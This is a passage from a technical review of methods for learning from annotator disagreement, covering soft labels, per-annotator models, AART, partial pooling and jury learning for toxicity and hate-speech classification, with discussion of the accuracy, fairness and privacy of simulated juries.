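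Discarding disputed items usually gave worse results than any of these methods. When Uma and colleagues trained the part-of-speech tagger only on words with high agreement, accuracy fell from 78.1 to 72.2 percent. Fornaciari and colleagues' auxiliary task gave the best accuracy of any method on part-of-speech tagging, 90.1 percent, but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10H from 65.6 to 62.3 percent.

As Xu and Jurgens point out, this comparison left out subjective tasks, where the case for soft labels should be strongest. Kurniawan and colleagues have since filled much of that gap by comparing 14 methods on six datasets that included hate speech, offensive language and misogyny, using both small and large language models. Soft labels and repeated labelling each beat majority labels in 68 of the 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Most of the exceptions for soft labels came from measures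 that count a single answer as correct, or from the large model on a small hate-speech dataset.

### Overconfidence about hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested soft labels on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators were split only between hate speech and offensive on 43 percent of the disputed posts in the test data. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain most of these splits, because annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as the basis for their decisions.

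A model trained on majority labels and one trained on soft labels were both 69.1 percent accurate overall. Both scored about 80 percent on posts with unanimous labels and 58 percent on disputed ones. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training target can't solve the problem and that researchers should change the annotation, for instance by replacing the three categories with a graded scale of harm.

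The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look, because the study scored the models against the majority label of three annotators. Suppose 60 percent of all readers would call a post hateful and 40 percent offensive. When three annotators split two to one on such posts, the majority label is "hateful" only 60 percent of the time. Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly could therefore score no better than 60 percent on these posts, so the test had little room to show an improvement.

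The models' confidence is more informative. When the majority-label model was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. The soft-label model gave 0.65, and a model with a separate output for each annotator gave 0.50, though this last model was less accurate on disputed posts. A moderation system could send such posts to a person when the model's confidence is low.

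### Sampling error

A soft label is only an estimate of how a wider group would answer. If the true share is p and n annotators are a random sample of that group, the standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose 60 percent of the group would call a comment "toxic" and five annotators label it. The standard error is then √(0.24/5), or about 0.22, so an observed share of 0.4 or 0.8 would not be surprising. In 32 percent of such samples, most annotators would call the comment "not toxic". Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 96 annotators.

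Errors of this size do less damage in training than you might expect, because errors in the soft labels tend to cancel over many similar comments. If the true share of "toxic" votes is 0.6 for every comment, the average target is still 0.6. Majority labels have a bias that doesn't cancel. With five annotators per comment, 68 percent of the majority labels will be "toxic", so the model learns 0.68. With 51, it learns about 0.93. Adding annotators therefore makes soft labels more precise, but it makes a model trained on majority labels more overconfident.

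The errors do matter when there are few similar items, or when a large network trains long enough to memorise each target. They also affect testing, since a model that correctly predicts 0.6 will look wrong whenever the five test annotators happen to split four to one.

### Who disagreed

A soft label also omits which annotator gave each label, and adding more annotators doesn't restore that information. One of the competition datasets described by Leonardelli and colleagues contains tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people from a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants had marked the tweet as hateful and the control group had not. The soft label for each of those tweets is 50 percent hateful, the same as if two people from one group and one from the other had marked it as hateful.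 A model trained on that soft label can learn that the tweet is divisive, but not that all three annotators from the group it targets considered it hateful. To learn that, the model needs training data that identifies which annotator gave each label.

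## How can a model learn how each annotator labels?

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can train an annotator model, which predicts how a particular person would label a text. Of the two main designs, one gives each annotator a separate output in the network, and the other represents each annotator as a vector, a list of numbers that the network combines with the text. Both begin with a text encoder, usually a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns a text x into a vector h(x).

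### A separate output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, treat predicting each annotator's judgments as a separate task. All annotators share the encoder, but annotator j has an output layer with its own weights Wⱼ and bias bⱼ, which gives each possible label a probability:

pⱼ(y | x) = softmax(Wⱼ h(x) + bⱼ)

Training minimises the cross-entropy summed over every label that somebody actually gave:

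L = − Σᵢ Σ_{j ∈ Aᵢ} ln pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the set of annotators who labelled text i, and yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave it. Missing labels add nothing to the loss, so annotators don't all need to label the same texts. If Anna and Ben both labelled a comment, each label adjusts the encoder and the output layer of the annotator who gave it. A developer who needs a single answer can take a majority vote of the outputs after training, instead of a majority vote of the labels before it.

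Davani and colleagues tested this design on seven yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech in the Gab Hate Corpus (about 27,700 posts from the social network Gab, labeled by 18 annotators) and detecting each of six emotions in GoEmotions (Reddit comments labeled by 82 annotators). Across these tasks, it predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, found much the same on three other datasets, where the two kinds of model scored within 1.5 points of each other. Even a developer who only wants the majority's answer therefore seems to lose little or nothing by keeping the individual labels.

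The spread between the outputs also measures uncertainty. Suppose five outputs give a comment probabilities of being toxic of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.58 and their variance is 0.15. If all five gave 0.58, the average would be the same but the variance would be zero. In the first case the model predicts a split between particular people, and in the second it cannot predict anyone's answer with confidence. An ordinary classifier would output 0.58 both times. Davani and colleagues found that the spread correlated better with annotators' disagreement than standard estimates of uncertainty did.

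Mokhberian and colleagues compared predicted with actual disagreement on each text. Models with a separate output for each annotator achieved modest correlations of 0.33 for offensive tweets, 0.23 for irony and 0.47 for toxic tweets. Most texts had only five to nine labels, so sampling error would have kept even a perfect model's correlation below 1.

### A vector for each annotator

Each annotator's output layer learns only from that annotator's labels. In BERT-base, which represents a text as a vector of 768 numbers, an output layer for two labels has 1,538 parameters. But many crowdworkers label only a few dozen texts, and some label only three.

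Recommender systems must similarly predict what someone will think of a film from a handful of earlier ratings. They usually represent each user as a vector, which a shared network combines with a representation of the film. Kocoń and colleagues applied this idea to annotators in 2021, using four datasets drawn from Wikipedia.

AART, the model that Mokhberian and colleagues propose, is a simple version. It gives each annotator a vector vⱼ of the same length as the text vector, starting from random numbers, and adds the two together. One classification layer, shared by everyone, turns h(x) + vⱼ into a prediction. The loss has three parts:

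L = L_CE + λ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ + α Σ L_C(j, j′)

L_CE is the cross-entropy on individual labels, as before. The second part penalises long annotator vectors, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The third is a contrastive loss, weighted by α, which pulls two annotators' vectors together when they gave the same text the same label and pushes them apart when they didn't:

L_C(j, j′) = − ln [ exp(−‖vⱼ − vⱼ′‖² / τ) / Σₖ exp(−‖vⱼ − vₖ‖² / τ) ]

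The sum in the denominator covers j′ and the annotators who disagreed with j, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to distance. Removing the contrastive part made little difference on two of the datasets, but it made results on the irony dataset vary widely from run to run.

The table gives F1 scores for three models at predicting individual annotators' labels: AART, a model with a separate output for each annotator, and a model trained on majority labels.

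| Dataset | Labels per annotator | Majority labels, annotators count equally | Separate outputs, annotators count equally | AART, annotators count equally | Majority labels, labels count equally | Separate outputs, labels count equally | AART, labels count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
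| Toxic tweets | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

Separate outputs beat the majority-label model on all three datasets when every label counts equally, which lets prolific annotators dominate the score. They do worse than that model when every annotator counts equally, with a clear gap on the offensive tweets. For many people who labelled little, predicting the majority's answer worked better than using their own undertrained output. AART avoided most of this loss. On the irony dataset, where everyone labelled about 200 texts, AART had little advantage over separate outputs.

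AART's vectors work better with few labels than the output layers they replace because each vector only has to adjust a classifier that has already learned from everyone's labels how text maps to answers. An output layer has to learn this for every kind of text from one person's labels. The vectors' size doesn't explain the improvement, since they aren't much smaller than the output layers.

The price is a simpler picture of each person. If the shared layer is linear, with weights w and bias b, the score for "toxic" is

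w · (h(x) + vⱼ) + b = w · h(x) + b + w · vⱼ

The annotator's term, w · vⱼ, is the same for every text, so the model can represent Ben's lower threshold for toxicity, but not someone who is strict about insults to immigrants and relaxed about insults to politicians. Separate outputs can represent that person, given enough labels.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, let the annotator's effect depend on the text. They multiply the annotator's vector by a weight computed from both the text and the annotator, then add it to the input of the language model, whose later layers can combine text and annotator in more complicated ways. They also tried a second vector, the average of learned vectors for the labels the annotator gave to other texts. The only information this vector contains about the annotator is how often they used each label, though the paper describes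 it as capturing the annotator's tendencies. With the smaller version of BERT, accuracy on individual labels was as follows.

| Dataset | Annotators | Texts per annotator | Text only | With label-frequency vector | With annotator vector | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Emotions | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Humour | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
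| Entailment | 496 | 24 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.4 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 64.6 |

The design works with more than a thousand annotators who each labelled a few dozen texts. But on sentiment, the label-frequency vector alone accounts for nearly 16 of the 17.5 points gained. Much of what the model learned there may be that some people choose "very negative" more often than others, whatever they are reading. This variation between people is real, but it reveals little about what each of them objects to.

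When Deng and colleagues tested on annotators who were absent from training, the vectors brought no gain on any of the five datasets. On the sentiment dataset, using both vectors together reduced accuracy from 43.9 to 37.9 percent.

### Partial pooling

Both designs share some information across annotators and keep some separate for each one, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose annotators call 25 percent of comments toxic on average, and a model gives that average as much weight as 20 labels. The model estimates a personal rate of (20 × 0.25 + 4) / 25, or 36 percent, for someone who has called four of five comments toxic, and (20 × 0.25 + 80) / 120, or 71 percent, for someone who has called 80 of 100 toxic.

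If four of an annotator's first five labels are "toxic", 36 percent is for most people a better estimate than 80 percent of how often they find comments toxic, because a run like that is often chance. But 36 percent is far too low for the few who really do find 80 percent of comments toxic, and the model needs many more of their labels to correct the estimate. AART's penalty on long vectors has a similar effect. The penalty is equally strong for everyone, but an annotator's own labels have more influence the more of them there are, so predictions for people who labelled little stay close to the shared prediction.

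Xu and Jurgens conclude from their survey that partially pooled models have been the most successful. In *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found that modeling annotators individually worked better than a majority-label model when the annotators shared an encoder, but worse when each had an entirely separate language model. Five annotators judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises, with 85 to 739 training labels per person. The separate language models had an average F1 of 44.0, compared with 47.6 for the majority-label model, 53.8 for separate outputs on a shared encoder, and 66.0 for a recommender-style model with annotator vectors and a shared encoder.

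Yet the best model usually gave all five annotators the same label, so it predicted almost no disagreement. In a related task, the annotators rated how concrete a comment is. Their ratings of the phrase "bike lane blocked by cars" covered the whole scale, with one low, two intermediate and two high. The recommender-style model predicted "intermediate" for all five. A variant with a separate encoder for each person got four of the five right, but using one copy of a language model per annotator is only practical with very few annotators.

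The recommender-style model hardly distinguished between annotators, so its 18-point lead over the majority-label model can't come mainly from modeling them individually. It probably learned the shared part of the task better from the separate labels. A high average score on individual labels is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured individual views.

Another option is to pool only annotators who tend to agree. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate the agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts both labelled, then sort the annotators into three or five clusters. They take a majority vote within each cluster and train one output per cluster. Of the 40 datasets they used, which covered 18 languages, only 15 had enough annotators to cluster. An output per cluster scored higher than an output per annotator on 11 of those 15.

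The improvement over majority-label training is harder to judge. On three of the 15 datasets, the majority-label model scored almost exactly the same as a model that always gives the most common label, which suggests that its training failed. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the majority label, so their results don't show whether the clusters preserve minority views. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else in their cluster is still outvoted.

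### Newer designs

Recent designs change which parts of the model annotators share. According to Xu and Jurgens, Ignatev and colleagues (2025) replaced stored annotator vectors with adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the language model. A second network generates each annotator's adapter, so the model can process a text differently for each annotator, as well as label it differently. DEM-MoE (2026) is a mixture of experts, a model with several sub-networks. It uses annotators' demographic traits to choose between them, partly to capture combinations of traits. Jury learning also uses demographic information, which it combines with annotator vectors, and lets a developer choose whose predicted labels count.

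Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, published in November, return to separate outputs but assign them to groups. Their model takes account of the annotator's group, a, and the group that a comment is about, t. An output for every pairing would be wasteful, because with ten groups on each side there would be 100 outputs, and some pairings in real datasets account for only about 1 percent of the labels. The model instead adds a vector for each group to the text,

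z = h(x) + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ

and sums the scores from one output for the annotator's group and one for the target's group. Ten groups on each side then need 20 outputs. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy, and each label adjusts only the encoder and the parts belonging to its two groups.

Gupta and colleagues report better predictions of group judgments on two toxicity datasets, and the method protects annotators' privacy because it needs no individual identifiers. However, it makes the same prediction for every member of a group on a given comment. If a woman regularly disagrees with other women, her labels only make the model less certain about how women will judge a comment. A later section discusses whether group membership is informative enough to justify this approach.

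### Which annotators do these models predict well?

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (October 2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets whose labels have an order, such as ratings from 1 to 5. The algorithms came from six families, including separate outputs, recommender methods and simple averages, and were tested on labels held back from training. The researchers then compared annotators within the same dataset and algorithm to see whether error was higher for people who disagreed with others more often or had labelled fewer texts.

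Mean squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared length of the scale for each standard deviation by which an annotator disagreed more often with others (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, that would turn a typical error of 20 points into one of about 25. The number of labels had no significant effect. The estimated increase in error for people who labelled less was 0.001 (interval −0.001 to 0.003), and even the top of that interval is only about an eighth of the effect of disagreement. Leaving out any one family of algorithms did not change either result much.

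This seems to conflict with the finding that separate outputs give poor predictions for annotators who labelled few items. But that weakness was largest in one design on one dataset, and an average over 15 algorithms could hide it. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test AART.

Both results would be expected if the models mainly learn the consensus. Such a model predicts annotators who usually agree with the majority well, and extra labels from one person barely change its predictions for that person. Part of the pattern may also have a less worrying cause, which is that some annotators label inconsistently. People who click at random disagree with others and are impossible to predict, and the study relied on the datasets' creators to have removed them. Careful annotators can be inconsistent too, so unless annotators label the same items again, nobody can tell how much of the extra error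 a better model could remove.

The comparison is also only between annotators, so the model may still predict dissenters' labels better than one trained on majority labels would. Mokhberian and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority and everyone else. Compared with majority-label training, AART reduced the gap from 14 to 7 percentage points on offensive tweets, from 14 to 12 on irony and from 20 to 5 on toxic tweets. Separate outputs did about equally well. Learning from individual labels therefore recovers some of the information that the majority vote discards, though it recovered very little on irony.

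These findings make the average score a poor guide for methods meant to recover minority views, because it can rise while predictions for dissenters hardly improve. They also give little reason to expect that more labels from the same dissenters would solve the problem, although the study only observed existing differences, without adding or removing labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models write guidelines that increase agreement. That suits prescriptive annotation, but in descriptive annotation it could improve the scores by removing the dissent that the models were supposed to learn.

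## How does jury learning work?

A developer who can predict every annotator's label still has to decide which annotators' labels should count. Averaging over the whole dataset gives most of the influence to the groups with the most annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers make this choice openly by specifying a jury composition, which sets the people or groups that fill the seats and their numbers. A model then predicts how jurors drawn from the dataset would rate each new comment. These jurors are simulations of real annotators, whereas the "jury" in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) is a panel of language models that grade text.

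Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxicity detection, a task on which standard scores can mislead. In their earlier work, a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.73 once they accounted for labels that differed from the majority.

### From seats to a verdict

The developer fills twelve seats, a default borrowed from American courts, by describing who should sit in each. A description can be as broad as "woman" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman", provided that the dataset records those traits. It can also name one particular annotator. For each new comment, the system then does the following:

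1. It draws annotators at random from those who match each seat.
2. It predicts the rating that each of them would give the comment.
3. It averages the twelve predictions.
4. It repeats these steps until it has 100 juries, and takes the median of their averages as the verdict.

Ratings run from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and a verdict of 1 or more counts as toxic. Suppose the predicted ratings of a comment average 1.4 in group A and 0.7 in group B. The expected scores of two possible juries are

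six from A and six from B: (6 × 1.4 + 6 × 0.7) / 12 = 1.05

five from A and seven from B: (5 × 1.4 + 7 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.99

The first jury calls the comment toxic and the second does not, so a single seat changes the verdict.

Individual juries vary around these averages because members of a group differ. If predicted ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, about 61 percent of juries with six seats for each group would call the comment toxic, compared with 48 percent of juries with five and seven. This difference of about 13 percentage points is enough to reverse the verdict. The score for the five-and-seven split is also so close to the threshold that a new sample of 100 juries would return "toxic" about a third of the time. The system reports the share of juries on each side, which shows how close a case is better than the verdict does.

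Taking the median reduces the effect of a few juries that include annotators whom the model predicts badly. It can't correct an error that affects most members of a group in the same direction, because that error would be present in every jury with members of that group.

Over many draws, the median settles close to the average of the group means, weighted by seats. So when a developer allocates seats by group, differences within a group affect how divided the juries look but have little effect on the verdict. Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly to avoid treating groups as uniform, and their interface shows where each juror falls within the group. They acknowledge that a single verdict can still hide disagreement among the jurors.

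The averaging rule also affects the outcome. If five jurors would rate a comment 3 and seven would rate it 0, the average is 1.25 and the verdict is "toxic", although most of the jury sees nothing wrong with the comment. The method uses a majority vote when labels are categories instead of ratings, and under that rule the same jury would let the comment through. A developer who chooses seats carefully but keeps the default threshold and averaging rule still lets those defaults influence the verdict.

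### How the model predicts a juror's rating

The ratings come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). The researchers paid 17,280 crowdworkers in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. Workers earned $1 for rating 20 comments and answering questions about themselves, which took a median of 13 minutes.

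Kumar and colleagues chose to collect five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78 percent of the comments, the share of the first five raters who found the comment at least moderately toxic was within 10 percent of the share among all ten. This comparison makes five ratings look more reliable than they are, because those five are half of the ten. But jury learning can work with few ratings per comment, since it predicts the missing ratings.

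Predicting an annotator's rating resembles film recommendation, but a recommender system can usually use other people's ratings of a film, whereas nobody has rated a new comment. The model's only information about the comment is its text, which BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns into a vector. Each annotator also has a learned vector of 32 numbers, as does each group, such as women or conservatives. A group's vector is trained on all its members' ratings and gives the model a starting point for annotators who rated few comments. The annotator's own vector captures how that person differs from the group, which is another form of partial pooling.

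A Deep & Cross Network, a design from large recommender systems, joins these vectors end to end into one long vector x₀. It passes x₀ through three cross layers, each of which computes

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

Here xₗ is the input to layer l, Wₗ and bₗ are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The multiplication lets the annotator's effect depend on the text. Unlike AART with a linear output layer, the model can represent someone who is strict about some topics and relaxed about others. Three ordinary network layers can learn further patterns, and a final layer outputs the predicted rating.

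Gordon and colleagues first adapted BERTweet to toxicity using a separate dataset. They trained the whole model for two passes over the ratings, minimising the squared error, then held the text encoder fixed and trained the rest for eight more passes. They stopped training the encoder earlier because language models of this kind soon overfit, while the new vectors need more training.

### Counterfactual juries and juries that follow the topic

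Once the model has predicted ratings for every group, a developer can ask how different the jury would have to be to reach the opposite verdict. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k has now, pₖ* its number of seats in the new jury, and sₖ its predicted rating. If the current verdict is "not toxic", the counterfactual jury is the solution to

minimise Σₖ (pₖ − pₖ*)²

subject to Σₖ pₖ* = 12, pₖ* ≥ 0 and (1/12) Σₖ pₖ*sₖ > 1

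where every pₖ* is a whole number. If the current verdict is "toxic", the last condition requires a score below the threshold instead.

In the example, the jury of five members from A and seven from B scores 0.99. Moving one seat from B to A raises the score to 1.05, with a squared difference of (5 − 6)² + (7 − 6)² = 2, the smallest of any change. The developer learns that the verdict depends on one seat. If the groups' ratings were 0.9 and 0.7, no combination of them could reach 1, so the problem would have no solution.

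Squaring the change in each group's number of seats favours spreading changes across groups. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a total of 8, while moving one seat from each of two groups to two others gives a total of 4, although both replace two jurors. The "smallest" change is therefore not always the one that replaces the fewest jurors.

The jury's composition can also depend on the comment. In one example from the paper, six seats stay the same for every tweet, and the other six go to women if the tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". In another, a news site gives four of its twelve seats to the group most affected by a story, which it identifies from the section the story appears in. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a parents' forum whose jury is half women and includes eight parents.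 The forum could add more women for comments that might be misogynistic.

When the jury depends on a post's topic, the rule that detects the topic can affect the verdict. A rule based on hashtags would send a misogynistic reply that never mentions "#metoo" to the ordinary jury. Topic models could catch more of these replies, but they would make it harder to tell users in advance who will judge their posts.

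### How accurate are the predictions?

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 unseen comments with 24,545 ratings in total. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual rating. A standard classifier, which used the same text encoder but made the same prediction for every annotator, had an error of 0.90. The error was 0.81 for a version of jury learning with group information but no annotator vectors, and 0.61 for the full model.

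| Annotators | Error of the standard classifier | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier's predictions were much worse for Black annotators than for any other group in the table, and jury learning almost closed that gap. But these are averages, and people who often disagree with others in their own group may still be harder to predict.

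Less than a third of the improvement, 0.09 of 0.29, came from group information alone. The rest required knowing which annotator gave which rating, but not necessarily detailed knowledge of each person's views, because some people rate everything higher than others do. Kumar and colleagues had already adjusted the score at which Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, counts a comment as toxic. Fitting this threshold to each person improved accuracy by 86 percent on average, while fitting it to demographic groups improved it by 22 percent.

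Gordon and colleagues cite this result, but neither of their baselines had information about individual annotators. A standard classifier with one adjustment per annotator would have been a harder baseline to beat. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the vectors and cross layers contribute beyond each annotator's general strictness.

In a second test, Gordon and colleagues took the 550 comments in the dataset that had ten raters each and treated each set of ten as a jury. Jury learning predicted the jury's average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. The advantage surprised them because these juries were drawn from the dataset's own mix of annotators. But with only ten people, the average depends a good deal on who they are, and only jury learning had that information.

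If the model's errors on ten jurors were independent, averaging them would reduce the typical error from 0.61 to about 0.2. The actual error is 0.27, which suggests that jurors share some errors, for example when the model misreads a comment and so misjudges everyone's reaction to it. Drawing more juries can't remove such errors. In the worked example, changing one seat changes the calculated verdict, but the two juries differ by only 0.06. The model isn't accurate enough to show that the same change would alter the verdict of real panels.

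### Which juries did moderators choose?

To see how people would use jury learning, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit. Each moderator saw sample comments from an imaginary platform and filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis excludes two moderators who used the option "Other" to mean "anyone", leaving 16.

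The moderators chose juries with 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Since 74 percent of the dataset's raters were White, the first ratio works out to about nine non-White jurors out of twelve. The non-binary ratio is so high because at most about 3 percent of the raters were non-binary. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten had given priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may have encouraged this, since it listed seven racial categories, and giving each a similar number of seats would produce a jury unlike the population of almost any real community.

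Jury learning predicted the ratings of jurors drawn for these seats with an error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. The moderators' juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6 percent of comments on average. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about comments whose decisions were reversed, but they also disagreed 37.2 percent of the time about the rest.

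The 13.6 percent is probably higher than it would be on a typical platform, where most comments are harmless and a new jury would change fewer decisions. Kumar and colleagues deliberately collected contested comments. Half of the dataset had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, which included the ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed most.

The comparison also changed both the mix of jurors and the model that made the prediction. Jury learning would classify some comments differently from the standard classifier even if its juries had the same make-up as the dataset. Running jury learning once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the dataset's proportions would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices.

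A changed decision is not necessarily a better one. No real community used these juries, and nobody asked community members whether they preferred the new verdicts. The simulated jurors also never talk to one another, because jury learning averages the opinions it predicts people would have on their own. In a courtroom, a juror from the group targeted by a slur can explain it to jurors who missed it, but a persuasive juror can also lead the rest astray.

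### Replications and later systems

The closest thing to a replication is *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). Xu, Derricks and colleagues rebuilt jury learning with a newer text encoder, ModernBERT, to compare it with their own model, DEM-MoE. On five datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations and doctors' communication with patients, jury learning was often among the second-best methods. It did much worse on toxicity, although that data came from the same survey that Gordon and colleagues had used.

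This doesn't refute the original result, because the test was different. In Xu and colleagues' toxicity data, only 40 percent of annotators overlapped between training and testing, compared with 85 to 92 percent in the other four datasets. The model gave all new annotators the same default vector, so it could not use the individual information behind most of its original advantage. When Xu and colleagues compared average ratings for each comment, DEM-MoE and the other leading models performed similarly on toxicity. The original test is closer to the intended use, because a jury can only include people whose ratings the model has learned from, but the new test shows how much the method relies on those ratings.

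*Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from judging comments to choosing what a community sees. A community names curators, and a model predicts which of them would upvote each post. The post appears in the main feed if the model predicts enough upvotes from the curators. Unlike the jury learning model, this one updates its predictions as other members vote. The researchers trained the model on four fifths of nearly two million votes from Reddit users who had made their voting public, and tested it on the rest. The model predicted individual votes with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for a version that predicted the majority's vote.

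Many of the test posts had also appeared in training with other people's votes. On posts new to the model, accuracy rose from 73 percent to 82 percent after ten other users had voted. Cura therefore works best when a community is already reacting to a post, whereas jury learning has to evaluate a comment before anyone has responded.

The choice of curators visibly changed the feeds. Twenty participants compared pairs of feeds to pick out the one a named group had curated, and they were right 85 percent of the time. In a sample of posts from a large forum for teenagers, 5.6 percent of posts in the ordinary Reddit ranking broke a widely shared norm, such as the one against personal attacks. The rate fell to 3.5 percent when all reasonably active members served as curators, and to 2.5 percent when the curators were members who also upvoted posts in a lesbian community. The researchers decided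 which posts broke a norm with the help of crowdworkers, by a vote of two out of three.

Other successors examine classifiers. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced the public release of a tool that asks a user to rate 20 posts, predicts that user's ratings of thousands more, and shows where the predictions differ from Perspective's scores. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also uses techniques from recommender systems to find the human moderators whom a model least resembles. None of these projects let simulated juries moderate a live platform. Cura came closest, but it ran as a layer over existing Reddit data.

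### Is a simulated jury a fair procedure?

Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning as a form of procedural justice, which means they defend how it reaches a decision and make no claims about the outcome. Their best argument is that every classifier already has a jury. When a classifier is trained on majority labels, its jury is whoever answered the advertisement for crowdworkers, and most developers never examine it. Specifying who sits on the jury at least gives users something definite to object to.

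That argument supports disclosing the jury, but it doesn't settle who should choose it. In jury learning, the developer or moderator decides alone unless they invite others. In an American trial, opposing sides contest the selection of jurors, and courts forbid them to exclude anyone because of race or sex, as *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes. Jury learning lets a developer allocate seats by those same traits. The purpose may be to include people, but there are only twelve seats, and reserving one for a group closes it to everyone else.

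In the same study, a model predicted jurors' leanings with 81.8 percent accuracy from their attitudes to matters such as workplace discrimination, and adding demographic traits did not improve its accuracy. This suggests that developers could also allocate jury seats by attitude or experience where the dataset records them. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, asked raters whether they had experienced harassment.

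The people who choose a jury may choose badly. Gordon et al. acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a developer could leave out an affected group on purpose. He et al. similarly warn that communities could use Cura to suppress minority views. Counterfactual juries add another temptation, because they show which seats to change to get the verdict a developer already wants. Publishing the jury's composition would expose crude manipulation, but it would not reveal that a developer had picked one of several reasonable-looking juries for its verdict.

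Users may not accept jury learning. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (2021) cites an experiment in which people considered trial outcomes fairer when the jury was racially mixed. However, in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than either algorithms or juries of users, though whether they agreed with a decision affected their judgment more than who had made it.

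The juries in that experiment were human, so the result applies only indirectly to simulated ones. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a well-chosen jury would lead people to accept decisions they dislike. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, participants rated algorithms as the most impartial process but as less legitimate than expert panels.

A platform might also use the jury to avoid blame by telling an angry user that a panel of peers had decided, even though the platform chose the seats and the threshold, decided which comments went to a jury, and had a model predict the votes. Gordon and colleagues insist that organisations remain responsible for what their classifiers do. The people whose opinions the model imitates have even less control. Someone who rated 20 comments for a dollar can serve on thousands of simulated juries without seeing the comments or being able to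 correct a wrong prediction.

Jury learning also puts annotators' privacy at risk. Assembling a varied jury may require sensitive information about them, such as their sexual orientation, and an attacker could identify someone by combining a few traits with other records. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about the risk and using differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from a trained model.

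"Jury Learning: Integrating Dissenting Voices into Machine Learning Models" recommends that organisations publish the interface so that anyone can try out different juries. This conflicts with protecting annotators, because the interface displays each juror's background and past ratings. A public version would have to hide these details, so users could no longer check who the jurors are.

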